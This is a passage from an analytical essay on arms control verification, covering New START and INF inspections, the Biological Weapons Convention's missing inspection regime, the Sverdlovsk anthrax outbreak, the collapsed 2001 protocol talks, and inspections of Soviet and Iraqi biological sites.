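New START inspectors checked only a small sample of missiles. If one missile in ten carried an undeclared extra warhead, ten random counts in a year would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of them, and 30 counts over three years would have a 96% chance. Based on Russia's 2022 figures, cheating on this scale would add about 50 warheads, or less than 4% of the declared total. If only one missile in a hundred carried an extra warhead, the chance of finding one in a year would be about 10%. The real chances were somewhat lower because some of the ten yearly visits went to bomber bases.

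These figures apply only to missiles at declared bases. The treaty did not limit warheads in storage, so a state could legally keep spare warheads and load them onto its missiles later. Inspectors might have noticed the loading once it began but could not have prevented it.

New START also dropped START I's inspections of suspect sites and its continuous monitoring at Votkinsk, which could have revealed undeclared missiles. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* criticizes the treaty for keeping only two of START I's main verification provisions relatively intact. The criticism is serious, but the identifying numbers partly made up for the loss. An inspector who found a missile whose number was missing from the database would have had good evidence of cheating.

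The INF Treaty had already shown that a declaration could leave out missiles. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23s, a type of missile the treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had them too. American inspectors had visited the declared sites in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, but Moscow had not declared these missiles. It said it had transferred them to its allies before signing the treaty. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*, Slovakia kept some until 2000 and Bulgaria until 2002.

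### How the inspections ended

The INF Treaty banned the missiles permanently but allowed inspections for only 13 years. After the right to inspect ended on 31 May 2001, the two sides had to rely on satellites and other national technical means. In 2013 the United States began to suspect that Russia had developed a banned ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729. It raised the matter privately, then accused Russia publicly in 2014. Russia denied the accusation and said the United States had itself violated the treaty. The United States gave Russia 60 days to comply in December 2018 and left the treaty in August 2019.

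*The Role of Verification in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Dispute*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that a prompt challenge inspection would have left Moscow little room to deny the violation. This seems too optimistic. The dispute was about the missile's range, which inspectors could not have determined just by looking at it. The old inspections also covered only declared sites. RUSI itself accepts that Russia might have concealed the evidence or refused access.

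Mayhew and colleagues put much of the blame on the two governments for not fully using the treaty's commission, and recommend handling such disputes early and confidentially. But Washington did try confidential talks first. By November 2018 the two sides had discussed the problem 30 times, only two of them in commission meetings.

The underlying problem may have been that Russia no longer wanted to keep to the limit. Perkovich suggests in *No Losers* that Russia may have thought the military balance had shifted against it since 1987. If so, better inspections might have exposed the violation sooner without giving Russia any more reason to comply.

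New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia blocked them in August 2022 and postponed a meeting of the joint commission that November, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In January 2023 the United States declared Russia non-compliant for refusing inspections. President Putin suspended Russia's participation the next month, and by March Russia had stopped sending the required notifications. Moscow promised to keep to the treaty's main limits, but American inspectors could no longer verify this on site.

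The treaty expired in February 2026, and nothing had replaced it by April, according to Mayhew and colleagues. Each country can still watch the other's missile silos and submarine bases by satellite, but satellites cannot show how many warheads a particular missile carries.

### How intrusive were these treaties?

Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, tried to measure this with a dataset from Uppsala University in Sweden. They gave 31 arms control agreements a score from 0 to 100, based on six features:

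- how many verification mechanisms the agreement has
- how much access inspectors get
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- whether inspections happen automatically or the host can delay or refuse them
- what the agreement provides on national technical means
- how many stages of a weapon's life it covers

The first two features each have a weight of 2.0. Automatic inspections and coverage of the weapon's life each have a weight of 1.5, and the other two features have lower weights.

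| Agreement | Score | Access it allows |
|---|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 | Inspections by the other party, including at a missile plant |
| New START | 56.84 | Inspections by the other party |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 | Inspections by the other party, including at a missile plant |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | 48.82 | Inspections by the IAEA |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.47 | Observation flights over members' territory |
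| BWC | 18.82 | No inspectors |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 | Inspections of any station at any time |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 | Observation of activities on the seabed |

The scores are useful for separating the missile treaties from agreements with little verification, but small differences between them mean little. The BWC scores higher than the Antarctic Treaty, even though only the Antarctic Treaty gives inspectors a right of entry. New START scores almost as high as START I despite having far fewer types of inspection. The researchers chose the weights themselves during a two-day sprint, and their online tool lets users change them and see how the ranking shifts.

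The index also measures a treaty's terms, not how well the treaty works. New START would have had the same score in 2022, when Russia was blocking every inspection.

Wan and colleagues found that treaties on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on the index, on average, than those on low-risk weapons, though there were many exceptions. They attribute the highest scores to "political symmetry", meaning that both sides had similar reasons to demand verification and similar power to insist on it. This explanation is plausible for the American and Soviet treaties, but the index does not measure symmetry, so its scores cannot confirm or refute it.

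A companion analysis by Chennery and colleagues looked at who carries out inspections, covering 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. In agreements between two states, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 cases. In agreements among several states, they did so in 53% of cases, and international bodies handled the rest. These bodies also carried out nine of the 13 challenge inspections that the agreements provided for. Thirteen is a small number, but the pattern makes sense because a state may find an accusation easier to accept from an international body than from a rival.

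### Why missiles suited inspection

Missiles such as the SS-20 were easy to count because they were large and each side had only hundreds of them. Inspectors could also measure a missile against an agreed standard. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) stress in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that experts from either side could check such measurements independently.

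The missiles also passed through a small number of fixed places. An SS-25 could be moved around a forest on its launcher, but it had to leave the factory by rail and return to a base that satellites could see. At Votkinsk, 30 people could watch every exit from a large missile plant, but they could not have watched thousands of ordinary workshops.

Rough parity between the two countries made the burdens of inspection easier to accept. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union had to open 133 sites and the United States and its allies 31, but each country was both inspector and host. Each could respond if the other restricted access, which gave both a practical reason to be reasonable. Harahan describes how the treatment of Soviet inspectors at Magna affected the treatment of Americans at Votkinsk, and vice versa.

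Finally, the inspections exposed few civilian secrets. Most took place at missile bases and depots, where there was little commercial technology to steal. Magna was more awkward because a private company, Hercules, owned the plant, and the surrounding complex made rocket motors for other American nuclear missiles. The treaty kept the Soviet inspectors outside and let them examine only cargoes large enough to contain a banned missile or its longest stage. The Americans at Votkinsk were similarly restricted. They had to ask a day in advance to leave their compound of about 2.5 acres, and Soviet escorts went with them.

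## Why does the Biological Weapons Convention have no inspectors?

The BWC bans hardly any microbe outright, so an inspector cannot tell by measurement whether a microbe is allowed, the way inspectors at Votkinsk could with a missile. Under Article I, each party agrees never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep microbes or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The article also bans weapons and equipment designed to use these agents or toxins for hostile purposes.

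The purpose therefore matters as much as the microbe. A laboratory may keep a few grams of anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but the same bacteria are unlawful if the government means to put them in a bomb. A tonne of them would be very hard to justify. This wording remains useful because it covers microbes that nobody could make in 1972. But an inspector who found a fermenter full of bacteria would have to work out what they were for. Article I does not mention research, and a state may grow dangerous agents to develop defences against them.

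### A gentleman's agreement

British diplomats had given up on full verification before Britain proposed the ban in 1969. In 1968, the British ambassador told the disarmament conference in Geneva that a fully effective system was "beyond the wit of man" (Revill 2025, *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention*). The British minister Fred Mulley explained in July 1969 that the microbes used in war were generally the same ones that medicine needed, and that a militarily significant quantity could come from a building the size of "a small house or large garage" (quoted in Feakes 2023, *Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*).

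Moscow at first wanted one treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons. It changed its position in March 1971, and that August the two superpowers submitted identical drafts. According to the US State Department's history of the treaty, the UN General Assembly endorsed it by 110 votes to none, but France abstained, partly because it thought the international controls inadequate. China, which had taken no part in the talks, called the treaty a "sham".

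American officials had doubted that the Soviet Union would accept any on-site inspection. According to Cross (2021), the chief American negotiator, James Leonard, described the result as a "gentleman's agreement". Washington could accept this because President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and ordered American stocks destroyed, without waiting for a treaty. His officials doubted that germ weapons were much use to a country with nuclear ones. A delegate to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, where the talks took place, cited such promises as evidence that states could sometimes manage without controls, and warned that demanding perfect verification would kill the proposal at once.

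In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, American officials thought a rival would gain little by cheating with biological weapons, so they were willing to accept a low chance of detecting it. They wrongly expected Soviet leaders to see the weapons the same way.

### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, along with the United States and Britain. After signing, it built the largest known biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, nominally a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, whose institutes studied plague, smallpox and other diseases for the military. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

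An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The city had a military microbiology compound, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. This was plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock and people can catch it from infected meat. The KGB took away hospital records.

The United States raised the outbreak with Moscow in 1980, around the time of the treaty's first review conference, and got the same answer. Soviet doctors presented the meat explanation in detail to American audiences in 1988. Several Western scientists found it plausible, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade the Nixon administration to give up biological weapons.

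People who had worked on the programme revealed it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992. In April of that year a Russian deputy foreign minister admitted that the Soviet Union had been "violating this convention" with an offensive programme, as *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention* records.

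Scientists then reconstructed what had happened at Sverdlovsk. Two local pathologists had hidden tissue samples and notes from 42 autopsies. The damage in the victims' chests indicated that they had inhaled the bacteria's spores rather than eaten them in bad meat. Meselson led a team that visited the city in 1992 and 1993, interviewed victims' families, and mapped where the victims had been during the day in early April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip running south from the military compound. Sheep and cattle had died in villages further along the same line, up to 50 km away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April. In 1994 the team concluded that spores had escaped from the compound into the air.

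The West depended on the defectors and on Russian admissions to learn how much anthrax the compound was making and why, because the map could not show either.

Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, blame the treaty's failure to detect the Soviet programme on its lack of verification and its reliance on states' own reports. This is fair, but ordinary inspections might have missed the programme too. Biopreparat's institutes also did real civilian work, and the Soviet government was very unlikely to declare the military compound as a weapons plant.

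Much of the evidence about the accident, however, lay outside the compound, in hospitals, cemeteries and farms. Foreign doctors with access to the city in 1979 could have gathered it without seeing any military secrets. In *Allergic Reaction*, a 2001 defence of the later attempt to add inspections, Rosenberg argues that a right to demand an investigation would have forced Moscow to break the treaty openly by refusing. Rosenberg adds that the attention might have slowed the Soviet programme, but that seems more doubtful because Soviet leaders were already violating the treaty on a huge scale.

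### Twenty-one ways to look

As the Cold War was ending, the parties decided in 1991 to find out whether compliance with the treaty could be verified. They set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, which met four times in 1992 and 1993 and identified 21 possible verification measures.

| Where | Type | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Off-site | Information monitoring | Surveillance of publications; surveillance of legislation; data on transfers and production; information sharing among states |
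| Off-site | Data exchange | Declarations; notifications |
| Off-site | Remote sensing | Satellites; aircraft; ground-based surveillance |
| Off-site | Inspection | Sampling and identification; observation; auditing |
| On-site | Exchange visits | Visits under international arrangements |
| On-site | Inspection | Interviews; visual inspection; identification of key equipment; auditing; sampling and identification; medical examination |
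| On-site | Continuous monitoring | By instruments; by personnel |

Satellites made SALT I possible, but they are of little use against a weapons plant the size of a garage. Verification would depend mostly on people comparing different kinds of evidence. For example, inspectors at a vaccine plant could compare the size of its fermenters with its sales, check its purchases of nutrients, and ask staff about any gap. Samples might reveal a microbe that the plant had no reason to keep, but they might also contain a strain that the company had spent years developing and did not want anyone else to have.

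VEREX concluded that some of the measures would strengthen the treaty and could be useful "to varying degrees" in raising confidence that states were complying. The experts did not promise that any combination of them would reliably detect a violation.

### What the draft protocol required

In 1994 the parties created the Ad Hoc Group, open to all of them, to negotiate a legally binding addition to the treaty. Its mandate covered definitions, confidence-building measures, compliance and peaceful cooperation in biology, so governments that mainly wanted inspections had to bargain with governments that mainly wanted access to technology.

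The talks began in 1995, and by 2001 the working draft contained about 1,100 pairs of square brackets, the usual mark for disputed wording. That March the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, issued a "composite text" with his own proposed compromises. Feakes describes its three main parts:

- **Declarations.** Each state would report every year on its most relevant facilities. Six kinds of activity or facility would trigger a declaration.
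- **Visits.** Inspectors would visit some declared sites at random. Other visits would clear up questions about a declaration or help a state that asked for assistance.
- **Investigations.** A state that suspected a violation could request an investigation of a facility, or a field investigation of a suspected attack.

A new international organisation would run the system, much as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does for chemical weapons.

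The random visits were less intrusive than a missile inspection, because the host would control access and inspectors could not take samples. According to Rosenberg, American negotiators had insisted on these limits. They had also weakened the stated purpose of the visits from "confirming the accuracy of declarations" to increasing confidence in their "consistency".

Rosenberg reports that other governments carried out 12 trial visits during the negotiations, half of them with foreign participants or observers. The governments concluded from every trial that such visits would increase confidence in compliance and that the hosts could protect confidential information. The United States submitted no official trial reports. The trials are better evidence about confidentiality than about detection, because the hosts were volunteers, mostly American allies, with no obvious reason to deceive their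 visitors.

### The American rejection

On 25 July 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the text, even with changes. The first of several reasons he gave in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) was the number of places where someone could make a biological weapon. The United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and they opened, closed and moved too often for any list to stay accurate.

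Mahley argued that a ban on chemical weapons was easier to verify. The weapons' immediate ingredients are toxic and corrosive, so making them takes recognisable equipment, and production is economical only in a limited number of plants. Inspectors can visit all of these plants regularly, and an undeclared one would itself look suspicious. By contrast, almost any sizeable biological facility could be used for weapons work.

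Countries would have had to declare only some of these facilities under the protocol, and inspectors would have visited only some of those declared. Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant facilities, declares 100 of them and receives five random visits a year. If the country put a weapons laboratory in one of the 10,000 at random, inspectors would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of visiting it that year. The government could reduce that chance to zero by choosing a site it did not have to declare. Mahley also expected most visits to take place in countries with large biotechnology industries, which were the least likely to be making weapons.

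His other main objection was the trade-off between transparency and security. The United States had the largest biodefence programme of any country in the talks, and declarations detailed enough to cover all of it could show an enemy what the country could and could not defend against. Inspectors would also have had difficulty telling some of this work from the early stages of a weapons programme. In the late 1990s, American agencies had secretly built a small germ-production plant from commercial parts and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, projects they considered defensive.

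Companies also had secrets to protect. Mahley said that even the layout of a production line or the size of a plant could help a competitor. If a company used its right to shield such details from inspectors, rivals could claim that it had something to hide.

Rosenberg replies that the protocol was never meant to catch cheaters reliably, and accepts that it could not. Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director of the CIA, had argued that a government planning a secret programme would ideally hide it in a commercial plant, where it could buy equipment without attracting attention. If the plant had to be declared, the government would probably not risk a visit and would have to use a hidden site, which is harder to supply and suspicious if discovered. On this view, visits could be useful even if they never found a weapon. Declarations would also build up a record that intelligence agencies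 could use to notice when a site's equipment did not fit its stated work.

The deterrence argument is persuasive for a country with few places to hide such a site. It is weaker for a state like the Soviet Union, which used civilian cover but also had closed cities and military compounds.

Mahley had made much the same case as Rosenberg in September 2000, when he told Congress that the United States had never expected the protocol to make the treaty "effectively verifiable". It wanted more transparency, which could make cheating harder. He was also confident that negotiators could protect American secrets, because inspections under the chemical weapons treaty had shown how to do it. But in July 2001 he said the safeguards were insufficient. The main change in between was a new administration. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that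 its review found 37 problems with the text. Secretary of State Colin Powell suggested that the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated policy on biological weapons in the Clinton White House, replied that the Clinton administration would have "embraced" the protocol.

Rosenberg is also right that American negotiators helped to create the weaknesses they complained about. They had opposed declarations of many biodefence sites and of production plants that did not make vaccines, then objected that the text missed relevant facilities. Mahley answered that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not have produced reliable information, a claim that none of the 12 trials could settle.

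James Leonard, who had called the original treaty a gentleman's agreement, acknowledged the protocol's flaws but said that completing it would make the United States safer. His testimony was reported alongside Mahley's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001).

### Russia, China and the export quarrel

The American announcement ended the talks, but they might have failed anyway. One long-running dispute was about trade. Article III forbids states to help anyone acquire biological weapons, while Article X commits them to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Western governments coordinated their export restrictions through the Australia Group, an informal association of supplier states. Many developing countries thought the group discriminated against them.

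Varma, who negotiated for India, recalls that China, India, Pakistan and Iran wanted the protocol to set common criteria for national export controls. Iran and Cuba went further and wanted to dissolve the Australia Group, which India later joined. Their complaint had some force, since a country could open its laboratories to inspectors and still be unable to buy a fermenter. Mahley replied that the BWC was a disarmament treaty, "not a trade treaty", and that the United States would not give up a tool that was already slowing the spread of weapons. Rosenberg thought this concern was unfounded because the composite text contained only guidelines on exports and left each state free to decide.

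Russia wanted the protocol to define key terms and set thresholds for how much of an agent a state could hold. Varma thinks this was reasonable, because judging a stock by its purpose gives inspectors little to measure. But the Americans suspected Russia of trying to create loopholes for its own programme. Thresholds also work poorly for living things. Bacteria that double every half hour multiply about a thousandfold in five hours, so a stock that was under the limit in the morning could exceed it by the afternoon.

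Russia also opposed investigations of unusual disease outbreaks. Like India, it worried that a rival could use a natural outbreak to make a false accusation. But after Sverdlovsk, giving up these investigations was a serious loss, because an outbreak investigation was probably the best chance of exposing the Soviet programme from outside.

Accounts differ on how close the talks were to success. Pearson, Dando and Sims stress in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* that more than 50 of the roughly 55 states taking part had backed the composite text as the basis for a final decision. But backing it as a basis still left room for major changes. Rissanen (2001) reports in *A Turning Point to Nowhere* that six areas remained unresolved, including definitions and investigations. Some diplomats suspected others of endorsing the text only because they expected the United States to reject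 it. The European Union wanted visits that would actually check declarations, and the United States had resisted such visits for years. Australia disagreed with the American decision but said publicly that the difficulties went well beyond it.

Most governments saw no point in continuing without the United States, which had the world's largest biotechnology industry. They expected Russia and China to stay out if the United States did, leaving the protocol's supporters to inspect only one another. The group could not agree on a final report because some members wanted it to blame the United States.

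American policy changed little for the next two decades. A working group of the treaty's parties has been discussing verification again since 2023. In September 2025, President Trump unexpectedly promised the UN an AI system to verify the treaty. Officials had three months to work out the details, but The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* reports that they barely mentioned verification at a meeting in Geneva that December.

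### What a suspicious state can do

A state that suspects another of breaking the BWC can still ask for consultations under Article V, whose text says only that the parties will consult and cooperate to solve problems. In 1980 the parties agreed that any of them could request a meeting of experts open to all, according to *Background information document submitted by the Implementation Support Unit* (2018). Cuba was the first to use this procedure, in 1997, when it accused an American aircraft of spreading a crop pest. The United States denied it, and the meeting ended without a definite conclusion. Participants in such a meeting can compare documents and question the accused government, but they cannot send anyone to investigate on site.

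Under Article VI, a state can complain to the UN Security Council, which may open an investigation. The parties promise to cooperate with any such investigation. The complaint should include "all possible evidence", which is difficult when the best evidence is inside the accused state's laboratories. Any of the Council's five permanent members can also veto an investigation, so the Soviet Union could have blocked one into Sverdlovsk. No state used Article VI until 2022, when Russia complained about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine.

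The UN Secretary-General can also investigate alleged biological or chemical attacks, whether or not the states involved belong to the BWC. The Security Council and the General Assembly endorsed this power in 1988, as The Trench's *Meaning of Emergency Assistance* (2018) notes. Governments nominate experts and laboratories in advance, and a team can collect samples, examine patients and interview witnesses if the state concerned lets it in. The UN has used the procedure to investigate alleged chemical attacks, most notably in Syria in 2013, but never a biological one. The procedure covers only the use of a weapon, so it would not apply to an accidental leak from a secret weapons plant like the one at Sverdlovsk.

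## What happened when inspectors entered biological sites?

Although the BWC has no inspectors, foreign experts have entered suspected weapons sites under other arrangements. American and British teams visited Soviet and Russian institutes between 1991 and 1994, and the UN inspected Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. In 2018 Georgia opened to foreign experts a laboratory where Russia had alleged weapons work.

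### The visits to Russia

After Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989 and described Biopreparat's work, President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher challenged Mikhail Gorbachev about it. In 1990 Gorbachev invited a joint American and British team to visit some of Biopreparat's institutes. David Kelly, a British government microbiologist, took part in all the visits that followed and described them in *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002). His first-hand account gives Russian objections only as he reports them, and the teams' reports were still classified when he wrote.

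The two sides first had to agree which sites the team would see, how long it could stay and what it could record. These talks gave the Soviet authorities time to clean up the sites and prepare cover stories.

| Date | Visiting team | Places visited |
|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | American and British | Biopreparat institutes at Chekhov, Obolensk, Koltsovo and Leningrad |
| December 1991 | Soviet, with British observers | Dugway, Fort Detrick, Pine Bluff and a vaccine contractor in Pennsylvania |
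| October 1993 and January 1994 | American and British | Pokrov, Berdsk, Omutninsk and Obolensk |
| February and March 1994 | Russian | Two Pfizer sites and an animal disease centre in the United States; Evans Medical in Liverpool |

At Obolensk, officials kept the first team out of the plague laboratories and some test chambers, citing quarantine rules. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. Staff at Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad claimed their milling machines were for grinding salt. Ken Alibek, who took part in these visits on the Soviet side, confirmed after moving to the United States that the hosts had deceived the inspectors.

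The Soviet team that went to the United States in December 1991 saw what remained of the programme Nixon had ended, including derelict bunkers and weapons-filling lines. The team claimed that the Americans had mothballed their programme and could restart it. Kelly dismisses this as an attempt to match Western accusations with a Soviet one.

In September 1992, the three governments formalized the visits in a joint statement. Russia announced that it had ended offensive research and agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time, provided the visitors respected commercial secrets. Visits would come in batches of four, on 24 hours' notice. Later rules restricted sampling and recording.

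Each batch was limited to four visits, which led to a dispute over what counted as one site. The plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organisations that the visitors wanted to see. Russia treated each organisation as a separate site, so seeing one of them would have used up another visit.

Even so, the teams found evidence of past weapons work at Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk: large production areas in hardened buildings, safety features far beyond what the current work needed, and space for weapons-filling lines. This evidence pointed to activity after 1975, when the BWC took effect. Kelly concludes that the visits confirmed Western intelligence about Soviet violations but produced no "smoking gun", since every site could also have served peaceful purposes.

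### Reciprocity and the military sites

Moscow had insisted on return visits since late 1990. Kelly thinks this weakened the process from the start, because it drew attention away from the Soviet programme and let Moscow make accusations of its own. But he accepts that it also helped keep the visits going. The directors of secret institutes had never had to admit foreigners before, and it was easier to ask this of them if Americans had to do the same.

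On their return visits, the Russians inspected two Pfizer sites. In Indiana, they saw a disused plant that the American government had built during the Second World War to produce anthrax. The Connecticut site was part of Pfizer's current business, and the company was so worried about its commercial secrets that Vice President Al Gore had to intervene before it would admit the Russians. Kelly thinks the visits were unlikely to harm Pfizer, but the American drug industry reacted badly. He counts that reaction among the reasons the United States rejected the BWC protocol in 2001.

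Evans Medical had a much easier visit. The Russians suspected it of making anthrax, but it had actually packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops in the Gulf War. With help from government advisers, the company gave the visitors the access they asked for and showed that it had done nothing the treaty prohibited.

Military sites caused the greatest difficulty. Biopreparat was peripheral to the Soviet programme, and its institutes passed their results to military facilities that no Western team had seen. The right to visit at any time did not cover these facilities, and talks about them in London and Moscow in 1994 made little progress. The Americans and British gave a confidential account of their own past programmes in April. They found Russia's account, given in October, badly incomplete.

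By then the American and British governments had other negotiations with Russia that seemed more likely to succeed. The process ended in April 1996, when the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to his American counterpart and received no reply.

The visits made Western governments trust the defectors' accounts more and Russian officials' accounts less. Kelly reports that Western experts still disagreed about whether the programme was active, dormant or beyond revival. Managed access had made matters worse, because visitors who already doubted their hosts' explanations tended to assume the worst about any room they could not enter.

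### Seventeen missing tonnes

UN inspectors had much stronger rights in Iraq. The Security Council's ceasefire terms of April 1991 required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Council kept economic sanctions in place until Iraq had disarmed. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) could inspect sites without notice, fly over them, take samples and install cameras.

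Iraq said it had never had a biological weapons programme, only ten people doing basic military research. UNSCOM found the first strong evidence against this in purchase records for growth medium, the nutrient material on which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals use small amounts of it to diagnose infections. According to a United Nations report of April 1995, Iraq declared that its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year. But in 1988 a state purchasing agency had imported nearly 39 tonnes, enough to last the hospitals almost 200 years, although the manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five years.

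Inspectors found about 22 tonnes still in storage. Iraq claimed that it had sent the other 17 tonnes to hospitals, all in regions where riots broke out after the Gulf War, and that rioters had destroyed all of it along with the paperwork. Iraq produced documents to support this claim, then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

UNSCOM also checked Iraq's figures with suppliers. In December 1994 it asked several governments what they knew about biological sales to Iraq. JTA, a Jewish news agency, repeats a newspaper report that Israel supplied documents showing a British company had sold Iraq 10 tons of growth medium.

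The inspectors had also become suspicious of a plant called Al Hakam, which Iraq said it had built to make animal feed. It had expensive air filters suited to work with infectious material, and its layout and security resembled those of a military site. Iraq had built it in great secrecy and falsified the import papers for some of its equipment. The inspectors followed up by interviewing more than 50 Iraqis, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

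Iraq could not give an innocent explanation that covered the purchases, the missing stock and the design of the plant, although an innocent plant might have had unnecessary filters and an incompetent official might have ordered too much growth medium. In April 1995 UNSCOM concluded that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had bought the material for weapons and had already used some of it.

On 1 July Iraq admitted running an offensive programme and producing biological agents at Al Hakam, but denied putting them into weapons. On 7 August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Ten days later Iraq admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents, as the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) records. Iraq blamed Kamel for hiding the information and led inspectors to a large store of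 documents on his chicken farm.

Iraq admitted to the biological programme five weeks before Kamel defected, so Coe and Vaynman give the inspectors too little credit when they write that outsiders learned about most of the programme only because of his defection. But the defection does seem to have forced Iraq to admit to the bombs and warheads.

Recordings of Saddam's meetings, which American forces captured in 2003, suggest that the missing growth medium mattered because it made Iraq difficult to defend, even for sympathetic governments. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter of a book on coercion, quotes a meeting from May 1995. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, told Saddam that Russia and France, which favoured easing sanctions, had seen "a large gap they could not fight" in UNSCOM's findings. Kamel asked how Iraq could close the matter of "the 17 tons".

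This method suited Iraq because the country had bought its supplies from foreign sellers who kept records. Inspectors would have had less to check in a state that made its own growth medium.

### Why the inspections did not convince Washington

The admissions made other governments more suspicious. After the first one, the Security Council put off any consideration of lifting the oil embargo, and the American ambassador, Madeleine Albright, said that Iraq had a "credibility problem", as Aita (1995) reports in *Iraqi Biological Arms Program Sets Back Lifting of Sanctions*. A later CIA review judged that the 1995 disclosures had strengthened Iraq's reputation as a skilled deceiver, but that Iraq had in fact largely stopped hiding things that year.

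Iraq had also made its own case very hard to prove by secretly destroying most of its undeclared weapons in 1991, along with the records that could have confirmed the destruction. Inspectors wanted to draw up a material balance, which compares everything a state made or bought with what it used, destroyed and still has. They could not trust Iraq's figures for what it had produced or destroyed, so the United Nations (1999) reported that there was "no firm basis for either side of such a balance".

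The inspectors had good reason to be careful. Iraq had claimed to have destroyed 89 missiles in 1991, but the true number was 83. It had exaggerated the number to conceal that it could make missile engines itself.

Monitoring current activity was easier than accounting for the past. By October 1995 UNSCOM was monitoring 79 biological sites, including 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies, and its biological team had made more than 150 visits in six months. But this monitoring could not show whether Iraq had hidden old weapons elsewhere.

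UNSCOM therefore began to investigate how Iraq had concealed its programmes, and asked to enter military sites and presidential palaces. Iraq often refused. Coe and Vaynman argue that it was protecting Saddam's life. The United States was secretly helping his opponents, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The Special Security Organization, which had hidden the weapons programmes, also protected Saddam, so questioning its staff about weapons could have exposed how it guarded him. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to places of this kind.

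*Sanctions with Inspectors* puts more weight on Iraq's belief that cooperation would never end the sanctions. As early as August 1991, Saddam complained to his advisers that he had given up his weapons and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. In March 1997 Albright, by then secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. In 1998 Congress made it American policy to replace Saddam's government. Saddam told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". Iraq stopped cooperating that August, and the inspectors left in December, just before American and British air strikes.

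In both explanations, the United States could not make a promise that Iraq would believe. In Coe and Vaynman's account, the promise was not to use the inspections against Saddam, and in the chapter's, it was to lift sanctions. Doubt that sanctions would be lifted also fits Coe and Vaynman's model, since a state that expects no reward for complying has little to lose if inspectors catch it cheating.

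The sanctions explanation works better for the years before 1996, when Iraq was hiding a real weapons programme partly because it expected each admission to bring more punishment. The missing growth medium had little to do with Saddam's bodyguards. Coe and Vaynman better explain why Iraq later let inspectors into factories and breweries but tried to keep them out of palaces. The chapter itself accepts that American demands threatened Saddam's rule by 1998.

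Neither explanation fits the final months well. Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002, although it had little reason to expect relief. Hans Blix, who led them, recalled an "almost frantic" Iraqi effort to find evidence and people to interview. The chapter acknowledges that its theory cannot explain this.

Coe and Vaynman overstate their case when they claim that Iraq would have accepted full inspections if they had been harmless, and that this would have prevented the 2003 war. President George W. Bush said in April 2002 that he had made up his mind that Saddam "needs to go". In February 2003, an Iraqi official told Blix that war was coming whatever either of them did. By then, even a perfect inspection might not have prevented it.

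After the invasion, investigators found that Iraq no longer had any such weapons, but they concluded that Saddam had planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended. Washington was wrong about the weapons, and inspections in 2002 could have corrected that mistake. But it had some reason to distrust Saddam's intentions, and only monitoring that continued after sanctions ended could have addressed that concern.

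### Visits among friendly states

Since 2013 some members of the BWC have held voluntary peer reviews, in which a government invites foreign experts to see how it applies the treaty. France hosted the first. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg followed in 2015, Germany in 2016 and Morocco in 2017.

The reviews have varied a good deal. *Voluntary Transparency Initiatives* (2024), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that the German review covered military research on biological defence and included a visit to a microbiology institute in Munich. The Moroccan review covered the safe handling of dangerous microbes, with visits to five institutions.

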